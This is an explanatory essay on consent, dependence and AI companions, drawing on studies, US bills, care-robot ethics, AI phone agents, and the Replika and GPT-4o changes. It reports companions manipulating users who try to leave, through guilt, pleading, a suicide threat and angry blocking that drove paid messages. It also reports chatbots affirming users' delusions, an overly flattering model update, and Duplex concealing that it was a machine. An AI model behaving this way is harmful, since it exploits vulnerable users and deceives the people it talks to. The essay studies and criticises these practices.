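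### Putting a number on the risk

In 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of possibly heightened emotional attachment to it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report* that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. If OpenAI's rate held for all of them, about a million people would show such signs each week.

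Most newer figures measure something other than dependence. The Wheatley Institute's *Secret Soulmates* surveyed 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 about their use of romantic chatbots. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring dependence in *From Reliance to Overreliance*. They read 114 conversations that users of Character.AI and Replika had donated, leaving out role-play, and looked for behaviours that can indicate overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking support or deferring to the chatbot's judgement.

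| Figure | Among whom | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | ChatGPT's weekly users | Signs of possibly heightened attachment | OpenAI |
| 4% | British adults | Daily use of AI for company or emotional support | Kirk and colleagues |
| 15% | Americans aged 18 to 30 who are dating, engaged or married | Regular use of a chatbot as a romantic partner | Wheatley Institute |
| 63.2% | Donated conversations with companions | At least one behaviour linked to overreliance | Nguyen and colleagues |
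| 10.5% | The same conversations | Observable harm | Nguyen and colleagues |

The percentages vary widely mostly because the groups differ. OpenAI's percentage is based on a group that includes people who only asked ChatGPT for a recipe that week. Nguyen and colleagues studied companion users who were willing to share their chats, and a single message was enough for a conversation to count towards the 63.2 percent. Fewer than a tenth of users' messages contained such behaviour.

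Maya needs to know the chance that someone who starts using a companion like Julian will become dependent on it within, say, a year. A weekly snapshot can't measure that. Printing "0.15 percent" on her consent screen would be accurate about ChatGPT but would probably reassure her far too much about Julian.

Kirk and colleagues' trial offers something more useful. They sorted participants by whether each person's liking for the chatbot and sadness at parting had risen or fallen over the month, and 23.0 percent wanted it more while liking it less. That isn't a rate of dependence, because people whose ratings merely wobbled would also have landed in one of the four groups. The difference between randomised groups is more informative. For every 23 people who got a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person showed this pattern. When the conversations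 were also emotional, it was one more for every 11. Epidemiologists call this the number needed to harm. A company could turn it into a statement like this:

> Some people come to need a companion chatbot. In a four-week trial, about 4 more people in every 100 came to want the chatbot more while enjoying it less if it was built to seek a relationship rather than keep its distance. The difference was about 9 in every 100 when people also talked about their feelings. Nobody has measured this for Julian, or for use that lasts a year. Talking to Julian may make you feel less lonely tonight, but trials haven't shown that it reduces loneliness over a month.

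The statement has weaknesses. Wanting a chatbot more while enjoying it less isn't a medical diagnosis, and Maya talks to Julian for much longer at a sitting than the trial required. But the company could replace the trial's numbers with its own by surveying its subscribers after three, six and twelve months. It could ask whether they had tried and failed to cut down, and give new customers the results.

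### Companions that discourage leaving

Some AI companions discourage users from leaving when they try to. Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Most also shared excerpts from their chats. One young woman decided to delete her companion after an exam because she no longer needed its support, but its farewell made her doubt the decision. Another tried to break up with a possessive Character.AI boyfriend, and it told her it would kill itself if she left. Another user had created it, basing it on a mentally ill character from a book.

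Most of the pressure was milder. AI companions ended their messages with another question, or repeatedly asked whether the user really loved them. In one case, a woman's AI boyfriend would act angry and block her, and she used up her free messages trying to win him back and had to pay for more.

Chen and Hiniker call such tactics relationship-based deceptive patterns, designs that serve the product by exploiting people's urge to build and look after relationships. The interviews can't show how common the patterns are, because some participants had posted publicly about their companions and all chose which chats to share. They also can't show what the companies intended. A model might plead because a designer told it to, or because it learned to from romantic fiction. The difference matters much less once a company knows that its product pleads and that this keeps people talking.

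In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues studied how popular companion apps replied when users said goodbye. More than a third of the replies used guilt, teasing hints of something the user would miss, or similar pressure. In their experiments, manipulative farewells increased how much people wrote after saying goodbye by up to fourteen times. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment.

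These farewells interfere with the right to withdraw consent, which is supposed to protect people when a first decision turns out badly. An ethics board would not approve a study whose investigator wept and threatened self-harm whenever a volunteer tried to leave. If Julian pleads with Maya to stay, she still has the right to close the app, but the company has made that right harder to exercise.

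### Whether attachment makes a choice less free

Suppose the company asks Maya after six months whether she wants to continue, and she says yes at once. One could discount her answer because her time with Julian is part of the reason she wants to continue. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who were sadder at parting also intended to seek more AI companionship, and a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot increased that intention. On this view, Maya's answer reflects dependence, much as a smoker's desire for another cigarette does.

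A defender of AI companions could reply that the same is true of anyone asked whether she wants to stay married. Years with her husband have made her want him, she would be distressed without him, and she gives him time she used to give her friends, even though the early excitement has faded. We wouldn't usually conclude from this that she stays against her will. The defender could also answer the lack of a health benefit by pointing out that adults are free to spend their evenings on football or crosswords without showing that either improves their wellbeing scores.

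This reply seems right about attachment itself. Nguyen and colleagues accept that affection for an AI can be meaningful and need not reduce a person's autonomy. They reserve "overreliance" for reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or for cases where the person hands important judgements over to the system. Those criteria distinguish overreliance from attachment better than the strength of Maya's feelings does.

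In his work on free will, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt contrasted an addict who hates his craving with one who is content to have it, and argued that the first is moved by a desire he doesn't want to act on. If Maya sets an alarm for eleven every Friday, ignores it while Julian coaxes her, and regrets it on Saturday, then her "yes" at one in the morning is poor evidence of what she wants. If she looks back on those nights with pleasure, the late hour gives no reason to doubt her "yes".

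Contentment can't settle every case, because a product can also change what its users are content with. A flattering enough companion might leave Maya glad to depend on it, so it also matters who is influencing her. Faden and Beauchamp require a choice to be substantially free of control by others. A husband may influence his wife by sulking when she goes out, but Julian's company can test different ways of influencing users on thousands of people, find out which works best, and earn money from the result.

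The greater threat to Maya's freedom is therefore what the company does with her attachment. It will sometimes be hard to tell which features threaten her freedom, since ordinary warmth also increases attachment and many people want it. One reasonable test is whether a feature would still work if users knew what it was for. Maya can choose a warm temperament from a menu and enjoy it knowing what it is. A plea to stay would probably lose much of its force if a note beside it explained that the company had added it to keep people subscribed.

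Being as attached as Maya does not by itself take away a person's right to decide. A man addicted to nicotine can still consent to an operation and buy cigarettes. Treating dependent users as incapable of deciding would hand their decisions to somebody else, possibly the company that made them dependent. It is better to let Maya decide and restrict how the company may influence her.

### Warnings and design limits in gambling and smoking

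Governments have long combined warnings with design rules for products that people find hard to give up. American cigarette packets have carried health warnings since 1966, and in 2009 Congress also banned fruit and sweet flavourings in cigarettes. The European Union requires warnings on packets and limits how much nicotine a cigarette may deliver. In 2019 Britain cut the maximum stake on one type of betting machine from £100 to £2. Two years later its gambling regulator went beyond telling gamblers the odds and banned two features of online slot machines that made the odds easy to forget: automatic play, and celebrations when a player wins back less than the stake.

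The dating industry also offers a precedent. Chen and Hiniker describe how Match Group, which owns dating apps, used "someone likes you" notices to draw people back or get them to subscribe. The company came under a permanent US order that restricted deceptive advertising, required clearer disclosure and made subscriptions easier to cancel.

The comparison has limits. Smoking damages the health of a large share of lifelong smokers, and most gamblers lose money over time. The harm from AI companions, as far as anyone can tell, falls mainly on a minority of users, while others get some relief from loneliness. Rules as strict as those for cigarettes would take a lot away from people whose companions aren't harming them.

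Unlike the effect of a drug that grows with the dose, attachment to a chatbot can fall as the chatbot gets warmer. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, attachment peaked with the moderately warm version, at a multiplier of 0.5, and fell at full strength, where the chatbot seems to have put people off. The median model released in 2025 scored about 0.28 on the same scale, and models had been getting warmer each year. A regulator that banned only the most effusive companions might therefore push companies towards the version that people find hardest to leave. The coldest chatbot also left more people feeling worse after they said goodbye to it (15.8 percent, compared with 2.0 to 3.5 percent for the other versions).

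Rules about how a companion responds when a user leaves look more promising than rules about warmth. A companion could accept a goodbye in one sentence, without asking a question, making the user feel guilty or sending a follow-up message ten minutes later. Nobody would lose the comfort of talking to it. Chen and Hiniker put the freedom to leave first among their recommendations.

Gambling law also offers a way for people to protect an earlier decision. In Britain, a gambler can register with GAMSTOP to block herself from every licensed gambling website for between six months and five years. She can't cancel the block before the period ends. A gentler version for AI companions would let Maya decide on Friday afternoon when hers should close, and any change would have to wait until the next day. Maya would be setting the limit herself, so the usual objection that it is paternalistic would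 have little force.

She might open another app instead. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 110 people who already used AI companions a generic chatbot to talk to once a week. By the third week, they had begun to see it much as they saw their own companions. GAMSTOP avoids this problem by covering all licensed gambling websites at once. A scheme for companion apps alone would cover only a small part of the market, because people who turn to AI for company mostly use general-purpose chatbots. In Kirk and colleagues' survey, 68 percent of these people had used a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, while 5 percent had used a product designed for companionship.

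## When someone else makes the choice

Maya can set a closing time for Julian because she is an adult who understands the choice and because she decided to have a companion. Many people who interact with AI systems lack one or both of these advantages. A parent decides whether a child may talk to a chatbot, and a care home puts a robot in the lap of a resident with dementia. When a stranger's AI agent calls a shop, the person who answers learns that the caller is an AI only if the agent says so.

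### Parental permission and the child's assent

Paediatricians try not to say that a parent consents for a child, because people can only consent for themselves. In a 1995 statement, the American Academy of Pediatrics said that parents give "informed permission" and that doctors should also seek the child's agreement, called assent, if she is old enough to give it. The doctor explains what will happen in words she can follow, checks what she has understood and asks if she is willing. If she will be treated whatever she answers, the doctor should tell her so instead of pretending to ask.

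US federal rules for research on children usually require both a parent's permission and the child's assent. The child must actively agree, so researchers can't treat silence as assent. An ethics board can override her refusal if the study offers an important health benefit that she couldn't get elsewhere. The rules also prevent parents from enrolling a healthy child in a study that carries more than minimal risk and offers her no benefit, unless the study goes through a special federal review. A board can waive parental permission if asking a parent wouldn't protect the child, as with some abused or neglected children, but it must arrange another safeguard.

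### What Congress has proposed for minors

Suppose Leah, who is fifteen, wants to use a companion chatbot. Under the U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026), as four senators introduced it in April, a company that knew her age would have to tell a parent that she had tried to open an account, and get the parent's verifiable consent before opening it. If the parent later revoked consent, the company would have to disable the account. The bill also covers general-purpose chatbots, but not customer service bots or purely educational products. Children under thirteen could use a chatbot only through a family account, which would let parents limit time, turn off notifications and read every conversation.

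The GUARD Act would take the decision away from Leah's father too. The version that the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee sent to the full Senate in May 2026 would bar everyone under eighteen from AI companions, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation. Senator Hawley's office (2026) announced that the committee had passed it unanimously.

| | Research on children | CHATBOT Act, as introduced | GUARD Act, as reported |
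|---|---|---|---|
| Who must agree before Leah takes part? | A parent and, usually, Leah | A parent, once Leah has tried to open an account | Nobody can agree, because companions are closed to her |
| Is there a limit to what a parent can allow? | Yes, a limit on risk | A few, such as a ban on advertising targeted with her data | Yes, no companions at all |
| What if asking a parent would endanger her? | A board can drop the requirement | The consent rules contain no exception | Nobody asks a parent |
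| How does anyone know her age? | Researchers ask when they enrol her | The company has no duty to check, but can't ignore obvious evidence | Every companion user must prove they are an adult |

The CHATBOT Act gives Leah's wishes some weight, because the process starts when she tries to open an account. But the bill doesn't require a company to explain the chatbot to her and ask whether she agrees to her father's terms. If he chooses a family account, he can read a full record of what she writes. A teenager who wants to ask about her sexuality, or about her father's drinking, has good reason to know that beforehand. A company could easily add an assent screen that tells her who can read the conversations and lets her decline.

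Assent matters even more when the adult wants the product more than the child does. A grandmother may buy a talking toy for a six-year-old boy who finds it creepy. He can't evaluate its data practices, but he can put it in a cupboard, and the toy shouldn't call out to him after he does. The CHATBOT Act would do something similar for chatbots by letting parents turn off messages that the child hasn't prompted and making the most protective setting the default.

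The Senate Commerce Committee approved an amended version of the bill by voice vote in the summer of 2026, according to its notice *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. The committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor* explains that the amended bill would also require companies to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from materially assisting suicide. The House instead passed its own children's online safety package by 267 votes to 117 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). The Congressional Research Service describes the chatbot part of the House's KIDS Act as disclosures and referrals to crisis services. Tech Policy Press' *Senate committee advances four bills aimed at protecting children online* says the Senate committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, planned to keep negotiating with the House.

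### How teenagers use chatbots

In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a group that advises families on technology, 72 percent of American teenagers had tried an AI companion at least once. The Congressional Research Service, citing the same survey, reports that 12 percent used companions for emotional or mental health support and notes that this figure may include general-purpose chatbots. Most teenagers who have tried a companion therefore probably don't rely on it for support. But a rule limited to products sold as companions would miss some teenagers who rely heavily on an ordinary chatbot.

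Companies have an interest in keeping such rules narrow. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are trying to write state safety rules that exempt some of their main products. The article also describes Juliana, a Colorado girl who began using AI chatbots at thirteen and died by suicide within a year. Her case can't show how often chatbots contribute to suicide, or how much they contributed to her death.

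The largest recent collection of teenagers' own accounts of AI companions comes from Reddit. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, narrowed 895,600 posts from 260 forums to 3,930 that seemed to come from people aged 13 to 17, and took 17,053 quotations from them. The posters described comfort, a place to try out an identity and practice for real relationships. They also described dependence, trouble at school, and conversations that gradually became romantic or sexual when they hadn't wanted that. Knowing the companion was artificial didn't prevent guilt, a sense of obligation or grief.

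These posts can't show how common any of this is, because Namvarpour and colleagues searched for words linked to attachment, distress and overuse, and told the model that picked the quotations to look for dependence. A language model also guessed the writers' ages. In a check of 1,000 posts, 95 percent of its teenage labels were correct, but it missed about a quarter of the teenage posts.

The accounts do show a weakness in parental permission. In September, Leah's father agrees to a chatbot that helps her practise talking to people. By March she may be talking only to the chatbot, and he has not said whether he agrees to that. His power to withdraw permission helps only if he notices the change, and he is most likely to notice it by reading her conversations. A periodic summary of how long and how late at night she uses the chatbot would give him enough information to start asking questions,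 while leaving her some privacy.

### Limits that a parent can't lift

Some states limit the design of companion chatbots instead. According to Protzmann's *AI Chatbot Companions*, laws in Connecticut and Washington restrict techniques that could make minors dependent, including simulating loneliness or guilt when a user tries to leave and giving replies that isolate a child from friends and family. Like the limit on risk in research, these rules apply even if a parent thinks the companion is harmless.

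This approach seems better than a complete ban, because little is known about the size of the harm and some teenagers report real help. The case for it would be weaker if companies could keep the warmth that causes attachment and drop only the crudest tactics, and they quite possibly could. New York's legislature voted in June 2026 to ban companion chatbots for under-18s, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026).

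*People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model bill by three advocacy groups, would forbid a company to process a child's chats without a parent's affirmative consent. Each state would set the age cutoff at thirteen or eighteen. A chatbot can't answer without processing what the child types, so the parent is in effect consenting to the conversation itself. The option to refuse must be as prominent as the option to agree and take no more steps, and continued use doesn't count as consent. The company must also disable any feature that creates an unreasonable risk of emotional dependence for users it knows are minors. The bill doesn't require the child's own assent either.

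Critics of the federal bills think the bills intrude on families or on everyone's privacy. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's main complaint about the CHATBOT Act is the title of Mullin (2026), *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, opposes blanket bans and age verification and prefers parental controls with safeguards against documented harms. Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* argues that the bill's vague test for when a company "knows" someone's age would push it to collect more data. The bill expressly imposes no duty to verify ages, but a company that fears a lawsuit may check them anyway, so the objection has some force. The objection applies more clearly to the GUARD Act, under which Maya's account would freeze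 until she proved she was an adult.

Companies' own age limits vary. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters. Under its terms, OpenAI accepts users from thirteen, with a parent's permission until eighteen, although a teenager can easily tick a box saying that a parent agrees. The parental controls that OpenAI launched in September 2025 included a kind of assent. A parent or a teenager could invite the other to link accounts, and the link took effect only when the other accepted. If the teenager later broke the link, OpenAI told the parent. Parents couldn't routinely read the chats, though OpenAI could alert them to signs of serious danger. For someone of Leah's age, this arrangement is closer to paediatric practice than giving her father a transcript would be.

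### Capacity is judged one decision at a time

A diagnosis doesn't take away an adult's right to decide. In 1993 a patient with paranoid schizophrenia at Broadmoor, an English secure hospital, refused to let surgeons amputate his gangrenous foot. He falsely believed he'd had a great career in medicine, but the High Court found that he had understood, believed and weighed the advice about his foot. It forbade the amputation without his consent, and he survived with the foot intact.

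England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 follows the same approach. It presumes that an adult has capacity, and anyone assessing her must consider whether she can make a particular decision at the time it arises. She must be given practicable help to decide before anyone concludes that she can't, and an unwise choice isn't proof of incapacity.

Edith, a hypothetical care home resident, has moderate dementia. Staff offer her Paro, a robot in the shape of a baby seal that moves and makes noises when people stroke it. She can decide whether she wants it on her lap this afternoon. If the home later replaces it with a talking companion that stores what she says on a company's servers, she may be unable to understand the storage well enough to decide about it. In that case, someone else has to make that decision, but she can still choose whether to spend the afternoon with the companion.

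### The deception objection to companion robots

The philosophers Robert and Linda Sparrow made the best-known case against such robots in a 2006 paper on the future of aged care. They argued that robots can't give real care or friendship, and that people who feel loved by one are mistaken about something that matters a great deal. Most people want others to care about them, and wouldn't settle for falsely believing that they do. The Sparrows also feared that care homes would use robots to cut staff, leaving residents with even fewer human conversations.

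Robert Sparrow had earlier argued that to benefit much from a robot pet, people must deceive themselves about what it is. Russell Blackford replied in 2012 that this belongs with the small sentimental indulgences of everyday life, and that someone committed to truth can still allow them. People cry at films and talk to their cars. His reply is a good defense of someone who half-knows and plays along, but it works less well for Edith if she can no longer step back and remember that the seal is a machine.

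Trial evidence weakens the claim that the benefit depends wholly on an illusion of life. Wendy Moyle and colleagues studied 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes, giving some a working Paro seal and others the same seal switched off. Residents looked at and spoke to the working seal more, but the switched-off seal also did better than usual care on one measure of mood. Part of the effect may come from having something soft to hold, which involves no deception.

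What Edith believes matters more than whether it is true. If she thinks the seal is alive, she may worry that it's hungry, and staff can tell her they have fed it, or take it away if she stays anxious. If a talking device uses her son's voice and she thinks he has called, she may tell it things she would tell only him, and she may stop asking why he doesn't visit. The Sparrows' objection seems right about the voice but too strict about the seal.

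Whoever decides for Edith should look for her view first. Before she became ill, she might have said that she'd hate to be "fobbed off with a toy". Her present reactions count as well. The English Act generally forbids researchers to do anything that an adult who lacks capacity appears to object to, even if that person can't put the objection into words. A care home could adopt the same rule and remove the seal if Edith pushes it away. Staff should also record how many human visits she gets, because her enjoyment of the robot doesn't justify reducing them.

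Products for older people outside care homes raise the same issue in a milder form. ElliQ is a talking tabletop robot for older adults, and New York State's Office for the Aging reported "a 95% reduction in loneliness" from a pilot. The Congressional Research Service repeats the figure without describing any comparison group, so the figure is weak evidence. Another service, SeniorTalk, works through WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger and can start conversations itself. A daughter might well buy it for a father who has no cognitive impairment. She has no right to decide for him, and the service should ask for his consent before it sends a second message.

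### Grief, psychosis and suicidal crisis

Grief can lead people to make choices they later regret, but it rarely removes their capacity to choose. Mourners still arrange funerals and sell houses. A widow who subscribes to a griefbot in the week of her spouse's death needs a way to cancel and get a refund more than someone to declare her incapable of deciding.

A consent screen can fail completely for someone with psychosis. The Congressional Research Service describes reports of "AI psychosis", in which conversations with chatbots trigger or worsen delusions. Suppose a man believes that a chatbot is a conscious prisoner that can speak freely only to him. He reads a notice stating that the chatbot is software and takes it as proof that the company is censoring the prisoner. He may still click "I understand" without hesitating. He can still decide to ask the chatbot for a recipe, but the delusion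 has impaired his decision to keep discussing the prisoner. More disclosure won't fix that. The chatbot has to stop agreeing with his delusion, and not start again later in a long conversation.

The main problem with a consent screen in a suicidal crisis is that it delays help. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which was then more than a million people a week. Some of them would close the app if it answered "I have the pills here" with 300 words about statistics. Unlike an unconscious patient, a suicidal user may well have the capacity to consent, but a chatbot doesn't need her permission to show a crisis line and talk to her about staying safe, because neither deprives her of anything. A law that requires opt-in should say explicitly that both come before the consent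 screen.

The U.S. Senate's *CHAT Act* (2025) would have companies monitor companion chats for suicidal thoughts and send the crisis line's details to both the user and the parent's account. Leah's father would then know why he had received them. Telling a parent could often save a child's life, but if Leah's father is the reason she wants to die, telling him could put her in more danger. The rule therefore needs an exception like the one for abused children in research. Adults could decide in advance whom they would want the company to contact. Many American states already recognise psychiatric advance directives, which let patients record, while they are well, what they want to happen when they aren't.

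### When an AI voice calls

In American law, the rules on phone calls come closest to requiring an opt-in for talking to AI. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire got calls in which a fake version of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. The next month, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone services, ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. The Act requires callers to get a person's prior express consent before using an artificial voice to call their mobile phone, except in an emergency. Similar rules, with more exemptions, cover home landlines. For sales calls, the FCC requires the consent in writing. People can sue for $500 a call, and courts can triple that for deliberate violations.

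In August 2024 the FCC also proposed requiring callers to mention AI when they ask for consent and to announce it again when the call begins. But in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal trial courts needn't follow the FCC's reading of the Act. Judges must now decide for themselves whether a generated voice counts as "artificial". Most will probably say yes, since it is hard to think what else the word could mean. They may disagree about harder cases, such as a person who speaks through software that changes her accent.

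Congress wrote the Act with mass calling in mind, and it leaves gaps. It doesn't help people who place the call themselves, such as a bank customer who reaches a voice agent. It also has few provisions on artificial-voice calls to ordinary business landlines.

### An agent phones a bakery

Omar asks his AI agent to find a birthday cake for Saturday, and the agent calls Ruth, who owns a small bakery. The 1991 Act probably doesn't require her consent if her business number is a landline, but it may if she uses her mobile for work. Ruth's rights shouldn't depend on which kind of phone she owns. The FCC has long treated people who give out a number as having invited calls to it, but it is far from clear whether a number painted on a van invites calls from software.

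In 2018, Google demonstrated Duplex, a system that booked a haircut by phone in a voice full of "um"s. The salon worker apparently didn't know the caller was a machine. After criticism, Google promised that Duplex would identify itself. Google's later service for checking prices with local businesses announces that the call is automated and lets businesses opt out.

The agent could get Ruth's permission before it calls. Asking by phone would defeat the purpose, because the request would itself be an AI call, but she could state her preference on her business listing, where every agent could check it. This would suit her best, because her main problem may be the number of calls, which an announcement at the start of each one wouldn't reduce. Suppose 200 people in her town want a cake this month and there are ten bakeries. If each person calls two, Ruth gets about 40 calls. If each person's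 agent calls all ten, she gets 200, and the town still buys only 200 cakes. At two minutes a call, her time on the phone goes from 80 minutes to nearly seven hours.

However, a strict opt-in would stop agents from calling most shops, because few owners would get round to stating a preference. Omar could have rung the shop himself without permission, and Ruth publishes the number because she wants customers to ring.

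**Announcing the AI at the start** respects her claim not to be misled and takes about five seconds. If she then carries on, she has agreed by conduct to an ordinary enquiry, knowing that she is talking to an AI. Her agreement is less free if hanging up loses her a sale, so the announcement needs to come with an alternative.

**Offering a human.** The only human available may be Omar, who used an agent to avoid phoning. Google supplied staff for a while. It told the New York Times in 2019 that human callers started about a quarter of Duplex calls and stepped into about 15 percent of the rest. A small developer can't supply staff, but its agent can offer a call back or a text from Omar.

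For a business with a public number, the best arrangement is probably a listing that agents must obey and, where the owner hasn't set one, an opening like this:

> Hello, I'm an automated assistant calling on behalf of Omar Haddad, who would like a birthday cake for Saturday. I'll make a written record of this call. Is it all right to go on, or would you rather he rang you himself?

In return, Ruth should have one duty, which is not to refuse agents calling for people who can't easily speak on the phone. For them, an agent may be the most convenient way to ring a shop. American disability rules already require businesses to answer calls from official relay services, in which an operator speaks for a deaf or speech-impaired customer, the same way they answer other calls. If Omar had a severe stammer, a blanket refusal of agents would shut him out much as refusing relay calls would shut out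 those customers. An agent could say that it is calling for someone who can't use the phone, though other agents would soon say so even when it wasn't true.

The same arrangement wouldn't be enough for a call to Ruth's home. She hasn't invited strangers to phone her there, and she gains nothing from the call. Omar's agent should have her permission before it phones to ask, say, about buying her late husband's car.

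### Email, forums and meetings

Email is easier to ignore than a ringing phone, so an unsolicited message from someone's agent seems acceptable if the agent identifies itself and stops writing when asked. Ruth is corresponding with Omar if he reads and approves each message his software drafts, but if his agent answers her on its own, she is talking to an AI system and ought to know. The difference is serious on a dating app, where a woman might describe her divorce to a man's agent, believing that he is reading. She would have confided in something she never agreed to talk to, and telling her on the third date would be too late for her to choose otherwise.

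Forum members can scroll past a labelled AI account, but they can't easily avoid its replies to their own posts. The University of Zurich's hidden AI accounts broke a rule the forum already had. Where a forum has no rule, its members should decide, and a forum for comparing routers can reasonably choose differently from one for parents whose children have died. Even where AI accounts are welcome, a grieving parent should be able to switch off AI replies to her own post.

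AI note-takers join video meetings, record what people say and write a summary. When a note-taker only listens, the people in the meeting are closer to data donors than to interactants. Federal law in the United States generally allows a recording if one participant agrees, while about a dozen states, including California, require everyone's agreement. A proposed class action filed in August 2025 accuses the note-taking company Otter.ai of recording people who weren't its customers and training its models on their words without proper permission. Recording-consent laws don't clearly apply to a newer kind of note-taker that also answers questions or asks a quiet colleague for her view. When the host switches on one of these, everyone in the meeting becomes an interactant.

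A banner saying that an AI assistant has joined a meeting gives a junior employee very little choice, because she would have to object aloud, in front of her manager, to something already running. The host could instead ask for consent in the invitation, let people answer privately, and leave the assistant out if anyone says no, though someone would then have to take notes.

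## Changing the system and leaving it

An employee who agrees to an AI note-taker when she accepts a meeting invitation may change her mind halfway through the meeting. Her consent is valid only if she can withdraw it, and it covers only what she agreed to. Maya's consent to Julian has the same limits. The company could replace the language model behind Julian overnight and keep the name, voice and picture, and Maya would then be talking to software she hadn't agreed to.

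Maya can refuse the new Julian, but her refusal doesn't oblige the company to keep the old one running. If she has a claim to the Julian she knows, it has to rest on something other than her consent, such as what she paid for, what the company promised, or how much it encouraged her to rely on Julian.

### Replika in 2023

About half the users of the companion app Replika were in a romantic relationship with their companion. Subscribers paid $19.99 a month, or $299.99 for life, for extra features, including erotic roleplay. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data because minors could reportedly reach sexual content. It gave the company, Luka, 20 days to comply with its requirements. Luka tightened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay worldwide without warning. Companions that used to flirt back now replied "let's change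 the subject" (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*). Moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. Seven weeks later, Luka let people who had signed up before February go back to their original companions.

Whatever one thinks of their relationships, those subscribers had a fairly ordinary grievance, because Replika had stopped performing as promoted. *AI Mimicking and Interpreting Humans* observes that the law barely addresses companions that do perform as promoted and that users know are artificial. On Replika's Reddit forums, posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 in the month before the change to 321 in the month after.

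### The two removals of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, and many people who never bought a companion app grew attached to it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) traces what OpenAI changed. In April 2025, the company withdrew an update that had made the model too flattering. In August, it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o. Paying customers protested, and OpenAI reversed the removal within 24 hours (Techzine, *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*). In September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had picked.

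That switch raises a problem for consent, because a person who had chosen GPT-4o could get a different model when she was most upset. There may be good safety reasons for it. A short label naming the model that wrote each reply would let her see the switch without delaying the safer answer.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models now had the warmth users had asked for, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that figure covers all users, it includes the many who weren't paying and so probably couldn't choose GPT-4o. Even 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's users is probably a few hundred thousand people. OpenAI had named GPT-5.1 as one of the improved models. But according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, it retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, less than six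 weeks after the announcement, so anyone who had settled on that model had to switch again.

Wu collected 61,846 posts under the protesters' hashtag, #keep4o. Many went beyond affection, disputing whether the replacements were adequate and objecting to how OpenAI had made its decisions. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found similar complaints, including from people who had built their work around the model's quirks and objected that nobody had given them a choice. A hashtag mostly attracts supporters, so neither study shows how many users felt this way.

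### How people mourn a companion

De Freitas and his co-authors later compared the two cases using 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that the share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 percent on the Replika forum and from 20 to 33 percent on the ChatGPT forum. Mental health came up in about 20 percent of the Replika posts that expressed loss and about 15 percent of the ChatGPT posts that did. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes the Replika reactions as more loss-like. That may be because Replika sells intimacy, or because Luka gave no warning while OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance, but the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

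People who are upset post more, so these percentages don't describe users in general. In the earlier Replika analysis, daily posts quadrupled after the update. Posts with mental health terms rose from 4 to 63, still under 1 percent of the total. But the update very probably caused the reaction, because negative posts didn't rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update that June.

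To find out whether this was grief or just annoyance at a worse product, De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing several things forever. On a 100-point scale of mourning, users rated losing their Replika at 64, a favourite brand at 47 and a pet at 75. The list didn't include losing a person. Users expected to be about as disappointed by losing a favourite app as by losing their Replika, so the mourning score seems to measure something other than disappointment. The participants were committed users whom Replika's chief executive helped to recruit, and they were predicting their feelings.

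In two further experiments, users of various companions imagined an update and rated how much they would mourn. If the update made their companion cold, expected mourning was 51 points, or 39 if they could go back to the old version. When nothing had changed, the option to go back *raised* expected mourning from 8 to 16, perhaps because people suspected a hidden difference. Even when the update only made the companion better at understanding language, expected mourning was 21, compared with 14 for no change. A company therefore can't assume that users will see an upgraded companion as the same one with better software.

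Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, reviewed 14 studies of altered or lost companions and found a similar pattern. They included only open-access work and call their conclusion preliminary.

### Dynamic consent in biobanks

Medical researchers have long faced a related problem with biobanks, which keep people's blood and tissue for decades, because nobody can describe in advance every study that will use the samples. Dynamic consent gives people an interface where they can review and change their choices over time. *Introducing dynamic consent for improved trust and privacy in research* describes a cycle in which researchers explain a project, the participant agrees, and the researchers later tell her about results or a proposed new use. She can then agree again, revoke her consent or leave the study, and the researchers have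 to act on her answer.

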